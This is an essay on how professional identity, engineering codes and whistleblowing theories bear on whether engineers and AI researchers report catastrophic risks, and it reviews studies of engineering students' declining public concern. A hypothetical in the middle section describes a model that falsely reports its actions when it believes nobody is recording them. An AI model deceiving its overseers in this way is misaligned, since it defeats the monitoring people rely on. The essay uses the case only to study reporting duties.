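# Professional Identity and Whether Engineers and AI Researchers Flag Catastrophic Risks

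## What do "professional identity" and "flagging a risk" mean?

Professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a profession and accepting its standards. Engineers, doctors and scientists acquire it through professional socialization, in which newcomers learn a profession's values and habits during training and early work. Professional identity matters for public safety because the people who design bridges, aircraft, chemical plants and AI systems are often the first who could notice a serious problem. If they keep quiet, the managers, regulators and residents who depend on them may have no other way to find out.

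A professional identity can give people reasons both to speak up and to stay quiet. An engineering education teaches students to put the public first. It also teaches them, mostly by example, to trust test data over a hunch, to assume that a colleague's analysis was probably done properly, and to leave decisions to whoever has the authority to make them. These are usually good habits. According to *Challenges and facilitators of professional socialization*, a systematic review, experienced members of a profession pass on such attitudes whether or not they mean to. Medicine is similar. The model in *Professional identity of medical students* counts both the profession's values and acceptance of its hierarchy as parts of a doctor's identity. A junior doctor who has absorbed both has a reason to challenge a senior colleague's mistake and a reason to let it pass.

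### Strength, salience and content

*Development and Validation of a Chinese Version of a Professional Identity Scale* follows earlier work by Adams and colleagues in defining professional identity as the attitudes, values, knowledge, beliefs and skills that members of a professional group share. This definition describes the content of the identity, or what the profession expects a good member to do, but not how much that content matters to a particular person, or when.

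Identity strength is how much the profession matters to someone's self-image in general. Identity salience is how far it is on that person's mind at the moment of a decision. An engineer may care a great deal about being an engineer and still spend a budget meeting thinking only about the budget. In *Chronic and contextual identity salience*, Hinton, Koc and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers routinely confuse the two. Some studies that set out to measure salience measured strength instead, by asking people how important an identity was to them. Hinton and colleagues also divide salience into chronic salience, a constant awareness of the identity, and contextual salience, an awareness that arises only in particular situations. They tested their questionnaire on LGBTIQA+ participants rather than members of a profession, so the distinction applies to engineers more readily than the numerical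 results do.

Strength and salience tend to go together. *How Often Do You Think About Your Relationship With Nature?* reports a strong correlation between them for environmental identity, though its data could not show whether a strong identity comes to mind more often or whether frequent reminders strengthen it. Even so, a survey of how much engineers' profession means to them measures strength, while an experiment that reminds them of it just before a choice tests the effect of salience, so the two can produce different results without either being wrong.

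A strong or salient professional identity can make someone more or less likely to flag a risk, depending on the identity's content. Reminding a woman that she is an engineer might make her think of public safety, or it might make her think that engineers don't make a fuss without data.

### The profession and the employer

Most engineers have an employer as well as a profession. Organizational identification is the degree to which a person defines himself or herself by the employer. In *Combined Effects of Organizational and Professional Identification on the Reciprocity Dynamic*, Hekman, Bigley and colleagues (2009) measured identification with both in 133 family doctors on the staff of a nonprofit health plan in the American Pacific Northwest. The doctors rated matching statements about the plan and their profession, such as whether they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking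 about each. The paper reviews earlier studies that found the two kinds of identification somewhat correlated but fairly independent, so a person can identify strongly with both and feel a conflict between them.

Among these doctors, the link between feeling well supported by the employer and working harder for it was most positive when they identified strongly with the employer and weakly with the profession. It was least positive when they identified strongly with the profession and weakly with the employer. The outcomes were patient throughput and adherence to prescribing guidelines, which are very different from reporting a danger. Still, the result suggests that a professional identity can weaken an employer's influence on someone.

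Doctors score high on the professional identification questionnaire if they take criticism of doctors as a personal insult or feel embarrassed when the media criticize the profession. None of the questionnaire's statements mentions patients. A doctor with a top score might well be the least likely to expose a colleague's error. A study that finds "strong professional identity" on such a scale has measured attachment to the group rather than commitment to its stated duties.

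### Five steps from a danger to a warning

Flagging a risk means telling someone who can act, inside or outside the organization, that a danger exists. Most flagging is undramatic, like a comment in a design review or an email to a manager. Escalation means taking the concern to a higher or more independent authority after a first report fails.

The meaning of "whistleblowing" is less settled. Weil (2005), in *Engineering Ethics*, uses it only for passing information outside normal channels, which ruptures relationships and so needs a strong justification. The Engineering Council's *Whistleblowing*, a policy for registered engineers and technicians in the United Kingdom, also includes concerns raised within the workplace, and covers dangers as well as wrongdoing. In this broader sense, whistleblowing means that an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization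 who can act on it.

A danger can go unreported for different reasons. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley developed a model of why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarizes it, a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, decide what to do, and do it. A bystander can often help directly, but an engineer who reports a danger usually depends on somebody else to act, and that person may do nothing. In a workplace version of the model, the engineer therefore has to notice the danger, judge it serious, see it as his or her own responsibility, report it, and persist if the report gets no response.

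An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to distinguish these steps. It assumes that the employer ignores the first report. Each number is the chance that an engineer completes a step, given that they completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Weaker professional identity | Stronger professional identity |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the danger | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Judges it serious | 0.5 | 0.3 |
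| Sees it as own responsibility | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reports it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Persists after silence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five (multiplied) | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Here identity has two opposing effects, so the chance of a persistent warning barely changes. It makes the engineer far more willing to take responsibility for the problem, but also more inclined to trust the team's reassuring analysis. The chance of a persistent warning would have risen to 7.2% if only the sense of responsibility had changed, and dropped to 2.7% if only the judgment of seriousness had changed.

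A study that tells participants about a danger and says it is serious observes only the last three steps. For those steps, the same invented figures give 15% for the weaker identity and 24% for the stronger one, so the study would report a large benefit that would disappear in real workplaces. Many studies have roughly this design. For example, Cech and Finelli (2022) asked 120 American engineers to imagine that a supervisor had falsified data, and then asked how they would react (*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning about Ethical Issues?*). The engineers did not have to discover the problem or decide whether it was falsification.

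Engineers with the same training who look at the same data do not judge independently, so adding colleagues raises the chance of a warning less than it otherwise would. If ten engineers each had an independent 4.5% chance of warning persistently, the chance of at least one persistent warning would be about 37%. If their profession has taught all of them to discount a certain kind of evidence, each additional engineer adds little to the chance that someone will persistently warn about it.

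### How catastrophic risk differs from fraud

Much of what researchers know about reporting comes from cases of fraud and other misconduct. In a typical fraud, someone has broken a rule that everyone accepts, records could prove it, and the person reporting it wants the rule enforced. With a catastrophic risk, the danger is uncertain, often everyone has followed the rules, and there may be no earlier disaster to point to. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, for example, the evidence that cold weather weakened its seals was "sketchy but ominous" (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*). Alignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct, is harder still to flag because no such catastrophe has happened.

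The outcome also rarely shows whether a warning was right. If someone correctly warns of a 10% chance of disaster, nine times in ten nothing will happen and they will look like an alarmist.

Fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues and doubts about whether anyone will listen affect people in much the same way when the problem is fraud as when it is a catastrophic risk, so fraud studies can help explain why people do or don't take responsibility, report and persist. They are much less useful for explaining how people notice a danger and judge it serious, which are the steps where people are most likely to fail when a risk is unprecedented.

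Professional rules treat danger more strictly than other wrongs. *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a course text from EZ-PDH, recounts a case heard by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). An engineer at a defense firm had documented excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer had rejected his reports. The board held that he had a right, as a matter of conscience, to keep pressing but no duty to do so, and noted that the case involved no danger to public health or safety. Engineers therefore have the strongest obligation to raise the kind of concern that is usually hardest to prove. The Engineering Council partly eases this difficulty by interpreting "risk" as inadequate quantification and management of risk, so an engineer who can't show that a system will fail may still be able to show that nobody has worked out how likely failure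 is.

### The paramount duty and whom it binds

The paramount duty is the rule in engineering codes that public safety, health and welfare come first. The first canon of NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The code also requires engineers to act for employers and clients as "faithful agents or trustees" and forbids them to reveal confidential information unless the law or the code allows it. These duties rank below public safety. If overruling an engineer's judgment endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", though the code leaves the engineer to work out which authority that is.

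Engineering was a profession before it had this ranking. In 1877 the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) proposed a resolution that an engineer should not continue the work if his employers overruled him on serious risks to life. The board rejected it. Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, explains that its leaders considered professional conduct a matter of personal honor and found the proposal unnecessary, or even insulting. The society's first code, in 1914, covered dealings with clients and other engineers but left out the public.

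The electrical engineers' code of 1912, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, went further and made the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". It also required engineers to try to remedy dangerous defects and bring them to the client's or employer's attention, but it provided no further recourse if the employer ignored the warning. The American Association of Engineers declared the public welfare paramount in 1924, but that code had little influence.

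In the mid-1970s, Weil writes, almost all the American societies replaced a promise of "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public with the word "paramount". ASCE did so in September 1976. Conscience was only part of the reason. Hoke's (2011) account of ASCE's revision also includes government lawyers' attacks on the old codes' limits on price competition, and public scandals such as Vice President Spiro Agnew's resignation during an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract. The new codes kept loyalty to the employer but put it second.

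A professional society's code has little force by itself. In 1992, Luegenbiehl and Davis observed that the societies generally did not enforce their codes and that an engineer who broke one was unlikely to face even formal censure. State licensing law has more force. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Standards of Professional Conduct*, protecting the public is every licensed engineer's "first and foremost responsibility", and an engineer who is overruled in a way that endangers the public must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Oliver (2003) points out in *Whistle-Blowing Engineer* that engineers may also face civil liability for failing to report certain unsafe situations.

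The states differ on details that matter for flagging. Under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Responsibility to the Public*, an overruled engineer need only tell the employer or client what could happen, and these may be the same people who rejected the advice. Montana's rule, *Safety, Health and Welfare of the Public Paramount*, applies to duties within the engineer's "assigned responsibilities", so an engineer who spots a danger in a neighboring team's work could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't cover it. In the United Kingdom, engineers who neglect their professional obligations can lose their place on the Engineering Council's register, but the policy does not bind their employers.

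Most American engineers have no license. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) found exemptions in the licensing laws of all fifty states. Thirty-eight states exempt manufacturing engineers, and the same number exempt people working in defense, space or aerospace. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for an end to these exemptions, on the ground that exempt engineers do not face the same legal and ethical requirements. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, defended them in *Industrial Exemption* (2014), arguing that a properly insured company with sound safeguards has enough at stake in the safety of its products to protect the public. That argument is fair for faulty appliances but weaker for a disaster whose cost would exceed anything the company or its insurers could pay. Massachusetts dropped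 its exemption for gas company work after a 2018 pipeline explosion killed one person and injured 21.

A consulting engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge has a legal duty, imposed through licensing, to hold public safety paramount. In most states, someone designing a rocket can work without that license, and machine learning researchers have no equivalent one.

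## Does a professional role change what an engineer ought to report?

An engineer or researcher without a license may still have a moral duty to report a danger. Role morality is the view that a professional role creates duties or permissions that people outside the role do not have. If so, a role might oblige an engineer to report something a bystander could ignore, or it might excuse the engineer's silence because dealing with the danger was someone else's job. Philosophers have debated such excuses mainly for lawyers, who do things for clients that would look plainly wrong if they did them for themselves.

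### The separatist thesis

Philosophers call the strong form of role morality the separatist thesis. Von Eschenbach (2024), in *Virtuous Leadership and the Separatist Thesis*, takes the definition from Alan Gewirth: because of their expertise and roles, professionals have rights and duties that may differ from other people's and even conflict with them. The disputed claim is that a professional may infringe someone's rights because the role calls for it. Few people object to milder differences, such as doctors being allowed to ask questions that strangers may not.

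Alan Goldman asked in *The moral foundations of professional ethics* (1980) whether the principles for judging private individuals are also enough for judging professionals. He examined the view that ordinary morality still applies to professionals, but their role gives some considerations extra weight. He considered the institutional goals of law, politics, medicine and business separately, so a special morality could be justified in one profession but not in another.

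MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”* summarizes Richard Wasserstrom's essay, which describes the lawyer as an "amoral technician" who serves any legal end a client chooses. Another of his examples is the scientist, whose role is to expand knowledge without considering its uses, as in early atomic theory. A researcher who accepted that description would regard the dangers of her results as outside her job.

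The usual defense of the amoral lawyer is that the legal system works only if everyone keeps to their own role. A lawyer who refused to defend people she thought guilty would be doing the work of the judge and jury. Wasserstrom accepted this for criminal defense, where the accused may lose their liberty and the state has vast resources, but he doubted that it applied to much else lawyers do. *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation* gives a broader defense of a separate ethics for lawyers. It argues that law exists to settle moral disagreements by procedure, and that lawyers who act on their own moral reasons reopen what the procedure has settled.

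Luban (2009), in *The adversary system excuse*, argues against the view that "the lawyer is a technician". For Luban, excusing an act by appeal to the lawyer's role depends on a chain of justifications: a duty requires the act, the role requires the duty, the institution requires the role, and the institution is good. The act can be no better justified than the institution, and Luban thinks the excuse succeeds in only a few settings. Gewirth rejected the separatist thesis, which holds that a profession has its own morality, for a related reason. If an institution may sometimes infringe rights because it protects everyone's rights overall, then general morality is what justifies the infringement.

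Applbaum (2000) argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions", meaning that a role doesn't usually make a wrong act permissible. He imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In Roland, they do the same things, but as faithful agents acting for one another, and they take pride in their professionalism. The victims are no better off in Roland. The agents' promises to serve their clients don't justify the harm, because a promise to wrong someone else has no moral force. For the same reason, an employment contract can't oblige an engineer to hide a lethal defect.

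One of the better arguments for the other side appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, which reconstructs Applbaum's imagined debate with Charles-Henri Sanson, who executed people for the French king and then for each revolutionary government. Sanson argues that he must set his personal views aside, since an executioner who killed only those he personally condemned would be a hired assassin. Whatever its merits for executioners, this argument supports leaving a decision to the person with authority to make it, but not withholding information from that person, as an engineer does by failing to flag a danger.

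### Three pictures of the engineer

In the first picture, the engineer is an employee who supplies expertise and leaves decisions to managers. Deferring to managers makes some sense because they know about budgets, deadlines and other risks that one engineer may not see, and a company could hardly function if every engineer had a veto. But managers can only weigh a danger they know about. When a lawyer keeps quiet about a weakness in the client's case, an opposing lawyer has the job of finding it, but often nobody in a company has the job of finding a danger that an engineer keeps quiet about. So even an engineer who defers completely to managers has a duty to tell them about a danger. In this picture, though, the engineer has no duty to keep pressing after managers have listened and said no.

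The second picture makes the engineer a guardian of the public who must keep raising a concern. The wording of the paramount duty fits this picture. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a relevantly similar position. If so, the duty comes from what a person knows and can do about it, and a machine learning researcher isn't exempt because she isn't an engineer. The guardian picture also risks giving engineers too much authority. Their expertise lets them estimate how likely a seal is to fail, but it doesn't settle how much risk a society should accept.

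Michael Davis offers a third view, that a profession is a group of people who have committed themselves to shared standards. *Thinking Like an Engineer* (Davis, 2009) treats the code of ethics as central to being an engineer. Luegenbiehl and Davis call the code a "contract between professionals", though not one that anyone literally signed or promised to follow. The obligation rests on fairness, because people who call themselves engineers benefit from other engineers' good conduct. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998), Davis imagines an engineer who protests that he never promised to follow the code, and the profession replies that he committed himself when he claimed to be an engineer.

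Luegenbiehl and Davis explain why engineers would want a shared commitment to public safety by imagining work without one. An engineer asked to do something dangerous could object only on personal grounds. Her employer could treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with someone less troublesome. If all engineers put public safety first, her replacement will object too, so the employer gains nothing by firing her.

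They apply this to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Lund opposed the Challenger launch until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. They argue that he let down other engineers by giving in, since engineers can refuse an unsafe request only because employers expect their colleagues to refuse it too, and that he could not have wanted every engineer to make the same exception.

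The argument depends on most engineers behaving this way. Luegenbiehl and Davis admit that otherwise the code would have no practical force and Lund would have only his private judgment. This is a serious limitation in a new field. Davis's account gives researchers a good reason to establish a common standard, but it places little obligation on whoever objects first, who may well be replaced by someone willing to do the work.

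It can also be unclear whom the standard protects. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether the astronauts counted as "the public", since they worked for Thiokol's client. They reject a reading that covers only dangers that threaten everyone more or less equally, because few dangers do. A catastrophe that threatened all of humanity would be covered even under that reading.

### De George's conditions and Davis's alternative

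The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a test for going public in an article on the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. Engineers may go public if they meet three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

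An engineer has an obligation to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The first three conditions assume that going public needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* traces this assumption to a duty of loyalty that many business ethicists think employees owe their firms. Others see employment as an exchange of money for labor, which creates no such duty. The last two conditions make more sense given what whistleblowers suffer. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and prison, and asks whether whistleblowing might go beyond the call of duty. De George answers that people need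 not ruin themselves for a disclosure that probably won't work.

Davis thinks this account misses why people blow the whistle. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster when it was too late to save the astronauts. On Davis's complicity theory, the point of whistleblowing is to avoid taking part in a wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, an employee must speak publicly when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it if she stays silent. De George's defenders reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases.

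### A researcher with suggestive evidence

Suppose a researcher tests a new model at an AI company. In 6 of 200 runs, the model gives a false account of its actions, and only when it appears that nobody is recording them. She thinks there is a 5% chance that this pattern will lead to a catastrophe after release. Her colleagues think it is a quirk of the test. Her manager and then the board listen to her, disagree, and decide to release the model.

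She clearly meets De George's second and third conditions. The first is less clear, because it refers to harm that the product "will" do, and she thinks the harm probably won't happen. If a serious risk counts as harm, she may go public, but she is not obligated to, because her evidence would not convince an impartial observer that the model is dangerous and she has no strong evidence that publicity would stop the release.

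This result is odd when the stakes are very high, because De George's fourth condition requires the same standard of proof however many people would die. Suppose publicity has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe if the danger is real. Speaking out then has a 0.5% chance of averting it, which saves an expected 5,000 lives if a million people would die and 0.05 if ten would.

Convincing evidence may also be impossible to get in time. As Luegenbiehl and Davis describe the Challenger case, engineers had almost no tests below 40°F and had to extrapolate, and the use of the seals was too new for any manual of safety specifications to cover. The company also usually decides which tests to run. If it tests very little, its employees have little evidence and therefore, on De George's account, less obligation to warn anyone.

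There are nevertheless good reasons to ask for strong evidence before someone goes public. Most warnings of a 5% risk will not be followed by a disaster, and after enough of them people might ignore the one that is. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* notes that unjustified whistleblowing can also harm the organization. The researcher may be wrong for reasons she cannot see, such as a safeguard that another team has built. Publishing her evidence could also expose trade secrets or show others how to get around the company's monitoring.

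All these objections apply much more strongly to telling a newspaper than to telling a regulator in confidence. A regulator can ask the other team about its safeguard, keep the details secret and dismiss a false alarm without public panic. De George's conditions cover reporting to the board and then to the public, with no step in between. Reporting procedures inside organizations often require less proof. The ICO's *Whistleblowing policy and procedure*, which covers staff at Britain's data protection regulator, protects employees who reasonably believe that raising a concern is in the public interest. Employees who make allegations they know, or ought to know, are false may face dismissal.

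The researcher can also make a claim she can prove. In the later wording that TU Delft gives, the evidence must show that "her view of the threat is correct". She may well be able to show from test logs and meeting notes that the company saw a warning sign and released the model without finding out what it meant, even though she cannot show that the model will cause a catastrophe. The Engineering Council similarly treats inadequate quantification of a risk as itself a reason for concern. Her claim is a good argument for more testing, but a weaker one for abandoning the model. The later wording also relaxes the fifth condition, but she would still need good reason to believe that disclosure would probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

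Davis's theory avoids that last problem because it does not require that publicity will work. It depends instead on whether the company is doing something seriously wrong. The board heard her out and honestly disagreed, which does not look like the wrongdoing in a typical fraud. But if exposing the public to an unexplained 5% risk of catastrophe is seriously wrong in itself, and her work will contribute to the release unless she speaks, then she must speak. In its full form, the theory also requires that her beliefs be justified and true. She still has to argue about the evidence, but only to show that the company's conduct is reckless, and she was in the room when the board decided.

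The theory gives stranger results for people less involved in the release. A colleague on an unrelated project who came across the same test results would have no duty to disclose them, because his work contributes nothing to the release. The researcher could end her complicity by resigning. Davis's account covers only current insiders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive, since it excludes famous whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden. Resigning might be a decent response to a fraud she wants no part in, but if the danger is to everyone, it leaves the public just as exposed and removes the person most worried about the danger from the company.

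De George and Davis picture whistleblowing as a drastic act by one person. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) argues that it can instead be an ordinary practice within an institution. If the company routinely sent unexplained test results to an independent reviewer, the researcher could pass hers on as a 5% worry without proving a catastrophe or accusing her employer.

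## What does engineering education teach about public danger?

Davis's argument that engineers owe one another a commitment to public safety works only if most of them have that commitment. In the United States, they would mostly have to acquire it as undergraduates, because engineers can start work with a four-year degree, while doctors and lawyers go on to professional schools. Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, did the best-known research on whether engineering students learn their profession's responsibilities.

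### How students learn what counts as engineering

In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) says professional socialization happens in classes and assignments, but also in internships, summer jobs, friendships and hallway talk. She gives examples in an interview for Sketch Model (2022), an audio series about engineering classrooms. The courses that everyone must pass to stay in the program are technical, while other subjects are often electives or belong to another department. An instructor introduces a single module on technical writing as if it doesn't matter. Students joke about classmates who bring up the wrong kind of topic. When Cech asked as a student what a technology would do to society, her teachers and classmates didn't see why an engineer would ask.

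Homework and exams teach the same lesson. A typical question gives the dimensions of some pipes and asks for the water pressure. Cech would also ask what caused the pressure problem, which might be a wealthier area taking the water. Her concern is inequality, but the point applies to danger too. Because the question already defines the problem and supplies the relevant facts, a student can get top marks without having to find a hazard that nobody pointed out.

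Adding an ethics course may not help much. Cech argues that a separate course can backfire, because it suggests that ethics has no place in the technical ones. Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, surveyed 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China about what makes a successful career. Students who had studied ethics within other classes gave higher ratings to professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. Those who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course rated none of these higher. This fits Cech's advice to put ethics into technical classes, but it doesn't show that separate courses do harm. Frye and Streiner surveyed the students only once, so they could not tell whether the classes had changed the students' views.

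### A decline in concern at four colleges

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech followed 326 engineering students at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. She surveyed them in their first year, later in their degrees, and 18 months after graduation if they went into engineering jobs.

She tracked four beliefs. Three were about what makes a successful career: taking professional and ethical responsibilities seriously, knowing a technology's consequences, and knowing how people use machines. The fourth, which she calls social consciousness, combined four questions about how much students personally valued improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding, and helping others in need.

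Cech said in NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) that all four beliefs declined significantly. Average social consciousness fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the senior year, equivalent to one student in five dropping a full point while the rest stayed the same. Her 2010 paper, an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same project, gives averages for all four beliefs. For the career questions, it compares the first and third years on a scale of 1 to 5. For social consciousness, it compares the first and fourth years on a scale of 1 to 4.

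| Belief | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

Belief in professional and ethical responsibilities, which is closest to the paramount duty, fell least and stayed above 4. The two beliefs that fell more would help an engineer notice a danger, because accidents often begin when people use a machine in a way its designer didn't expect.

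The career questions are also ambiguous. A student who has noticed that employers rarely promote people for thinking about consequences might give a lower rating while still caring as much as before. But that student would also expect little reward for raising a concern.

Cech also asked students what their programs emphasized. In the 2010 analysis, third-year students rated their programs' emphasis on mathematics and science at 3.76 out of 4, and on ethical and social issues at 2.95. In the 2014 study, for each extra point students gave their program's emphasis on ethical and social issues, their later ratings of the four beliefs were 0.26 to 0.35 points higher. Cech finds this hopeful because it suggests that programs can increase students' concern as well as reduce it.

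The evidence for that is fairly weak. Students reported both their program's emphasis and their own beliefs, and those who cared more about ethics may simply have noticed it more in class. In the 2010 analysis, perceived emphasis, gender and college together explained only about 5% of the variation in how much students' overall scores changed. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the 2014 study, students' beliefs also varied little among the four colleges, even though two of them had set out to teach engineering differently. Students' views may have changed because of something common to engineering programs, or just because the students were growing up.

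UMBC quotes Cech as acknowledging that young adults may simply become more cynical. She had no comparison group of students in other subjects to rule this out, but she argues that an education meant to produce public-minded engineers ought to counteract such cynicism. Concern did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs, staying at about the same level as at the end of college.

### Three beliefs that could hide a danger

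Cech blames the decline on a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs. Her survey did not ask students whether they held these beliefs, so they are her explanation of the results, not a finding. She applies them mainly to inequality, but each could also affect whether an engineer flags a danger.

Depoliticization is the belief that engineers can and should keep political and cultural questions out of technical work. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014)*, quotes Cech's warning that public welfare may get "defined out of engineering problems". For example, an engineer might correctly calculate how often a valve at a chemical plant will fail. If a town has grown up beside the plant since it opened, and she thinks of land use as politics, she may never ask what a failure would now do to the town, or she may notice the danger and assume that the planning board is responsible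 for it.

Technical/social dualism is the belief that technical and social skills are separate and that the technical ones matter more. Cech told NSPE about a laboratory that was designing facial recognition software to help autistic children learn to read expressions. A visiting high school student pointed out that the software didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to test it on anyone else. The fault was technical, but the researchers would have found it only by thinking about who would use the software. The same belief could make a danger seem less serious to an engineer who gives an operator's complaint about a confusing alarm much less weight than a test result.

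The meritocratic ideology is the belief that talent and effort explain success, so existing rewards are fair. Cech worries that engineers who believe this will see poverty as the fault of the poor and therefore not an engineering concern. This belief could also make junior engineers too trusting of senior ones. If people are promoted because they are good at their jobs, the chief engineer who approved a design is probably right, and a new employee's doubts probably come from inexperience. That is often true, which makes the exceptions harder to recognize.

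### A later study that found no decline

Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*. They surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines in their first, fifth and eighth semesters, between 2015 and 2019. They asked Cech's four questions on social consciousness, slightly reworded, and the average barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95.

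The students also rated seven considerations in engineering work. In all three surveys, health and safety came first, ahead of technical considerations, and social considerations came last. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

The study's findings were mixed. Overall scores for moral disengagement, the tendency to excuse unethical behavior, stayed level, but scores on one part of the scale, displacement of responsibility, rose. This part covers excuses that blame someone else, such as a person who applied pressure. An engineer who thinks this way could more easily decide that a danger is her manager's responsibility once he has overruled her.

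Students also improved slightly on eight questions about ethics, from an average of 5.6 correct answers to 5.9, but a good score doesn't necessarily mean a student would flag a danger. In one question, a consulting engineer finds that chemicals could seep into the local groundwater. This is unlikely, but the contamination would be much worse than earlier estimates predicted. Her client tells her not to mention the risk when she presents the project to the county commission. According to the answer key, she should end her contract. Students get no credit for saying she should tell the commission or take the matter to the company's board, even though the commission may never hear about the risk if she only resigns.

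### Why the two studies disagree

The samples were quite different. More than half of Cech's students attended MIT, while Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines supplied 177 of the 226 students who completed all three of Howland and colleagues' surveys. Those 226 were only 30% of the 757 who had answered the first survey. The students who dropped out had started with similar scores, but their views could have changed differently afterward. All 757 had volunteered for a survey about ethics, and such volunteers may be unusually interested in the subject.

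Studies that follow only the students who stay in engineering, as Howland and colleagues' study and Cech's 2010 analysis did, can also miss a change in the profession. Cech told Sketch Model that first-year students with strong commitments to public welfare were more likely to leave their engineering programs. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 100 first-year students care strongly about public welfare, and 20 of them leave engineering, along with 10 of the other 50. Of the 70 who graduate, 30 care strongly. The share has fallen from 50% to 43% without anyone changing their mind, but a survey that followed only the graduates would find no decline.

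Cech's students also entered college earlier, in 2003. Howland and colleagues' students were there during the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race, and promoting racial understanding became more important to them. In Cech's 2010 analysis, that item fell the most of the four social consciousness items, accounting for over two-fifths of their combined fall. So part of the disagreement between the studies is about an attitude that has little to do with whether someone would report a cracked pressure vessel.

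The two studies can be compared on how students' views changed, but not on how concerned the students were at the start, because their answer scales had different labels. A 3 meant "very important" in Howland and colleagues' study but one step below "very important" in Cech's, so the similar starting averages of 2.94 and 2.97 don't show similar levels of concern.

I think the most useful way to reconcile them is to distinguish safety from the wider idea of public welfare.

 

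The students in Howland and colleagues' study put health and safety first and social considerations last, which is roughly what Cech's theory would predict for people who have learned to separate the technical from the social. A student can be committed to stopping a boiler from exploding and still think the misuse of a working product is outside their field.

Engineering education may prepare people better for familiar hazards than for unprecedented ones. Engineers recognize a weak bridge as a safety problem, but they may be slower to recognize a danger that comes from how governments, companies or users behave once a technology works. Students may be more likely to see alignment risk as a safety problem if they learn to think of it as a malfunction than if they learn to think of it as philosophy.

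An abstract in the National Science Foundation's research repository describes interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university, some of whom may go on to build AI systems. Most were deeply concerned about AI's ethical and public welfare problems, and most felt unready to deal with them at work. They said their courses often left out the ethics of AI or treated it as a "soft skill".

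A study at California State University may help show how widely Cech's results apply. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, planned to put Cech's questions to engineering students at five campuses every year from fall 2025. Half of the system's undergraduates receive need-based federal grants, whereas the average family income in Cech's sample was about $99,000. Wilson and Bowen cite research suggesting that students of color in science and engineering place more value on giving back to their communities, so their concern might decline less. But Wilson and Bowen (2026), in *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism*, argue that some of these students set aside moral doubts about working for weapons companies because they need a secure income. They have not yet published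 survey results, and students who started in fall 2025 will not reach their fourth year until fall 2028.

### What first jobs teach

All these surveys measured beliefs, and none recorded whether anyone reported a danger. A student who rates safety "very important" may still say nothing in a design review. The surveys also don't show whether ethics training changes what engineers later do.

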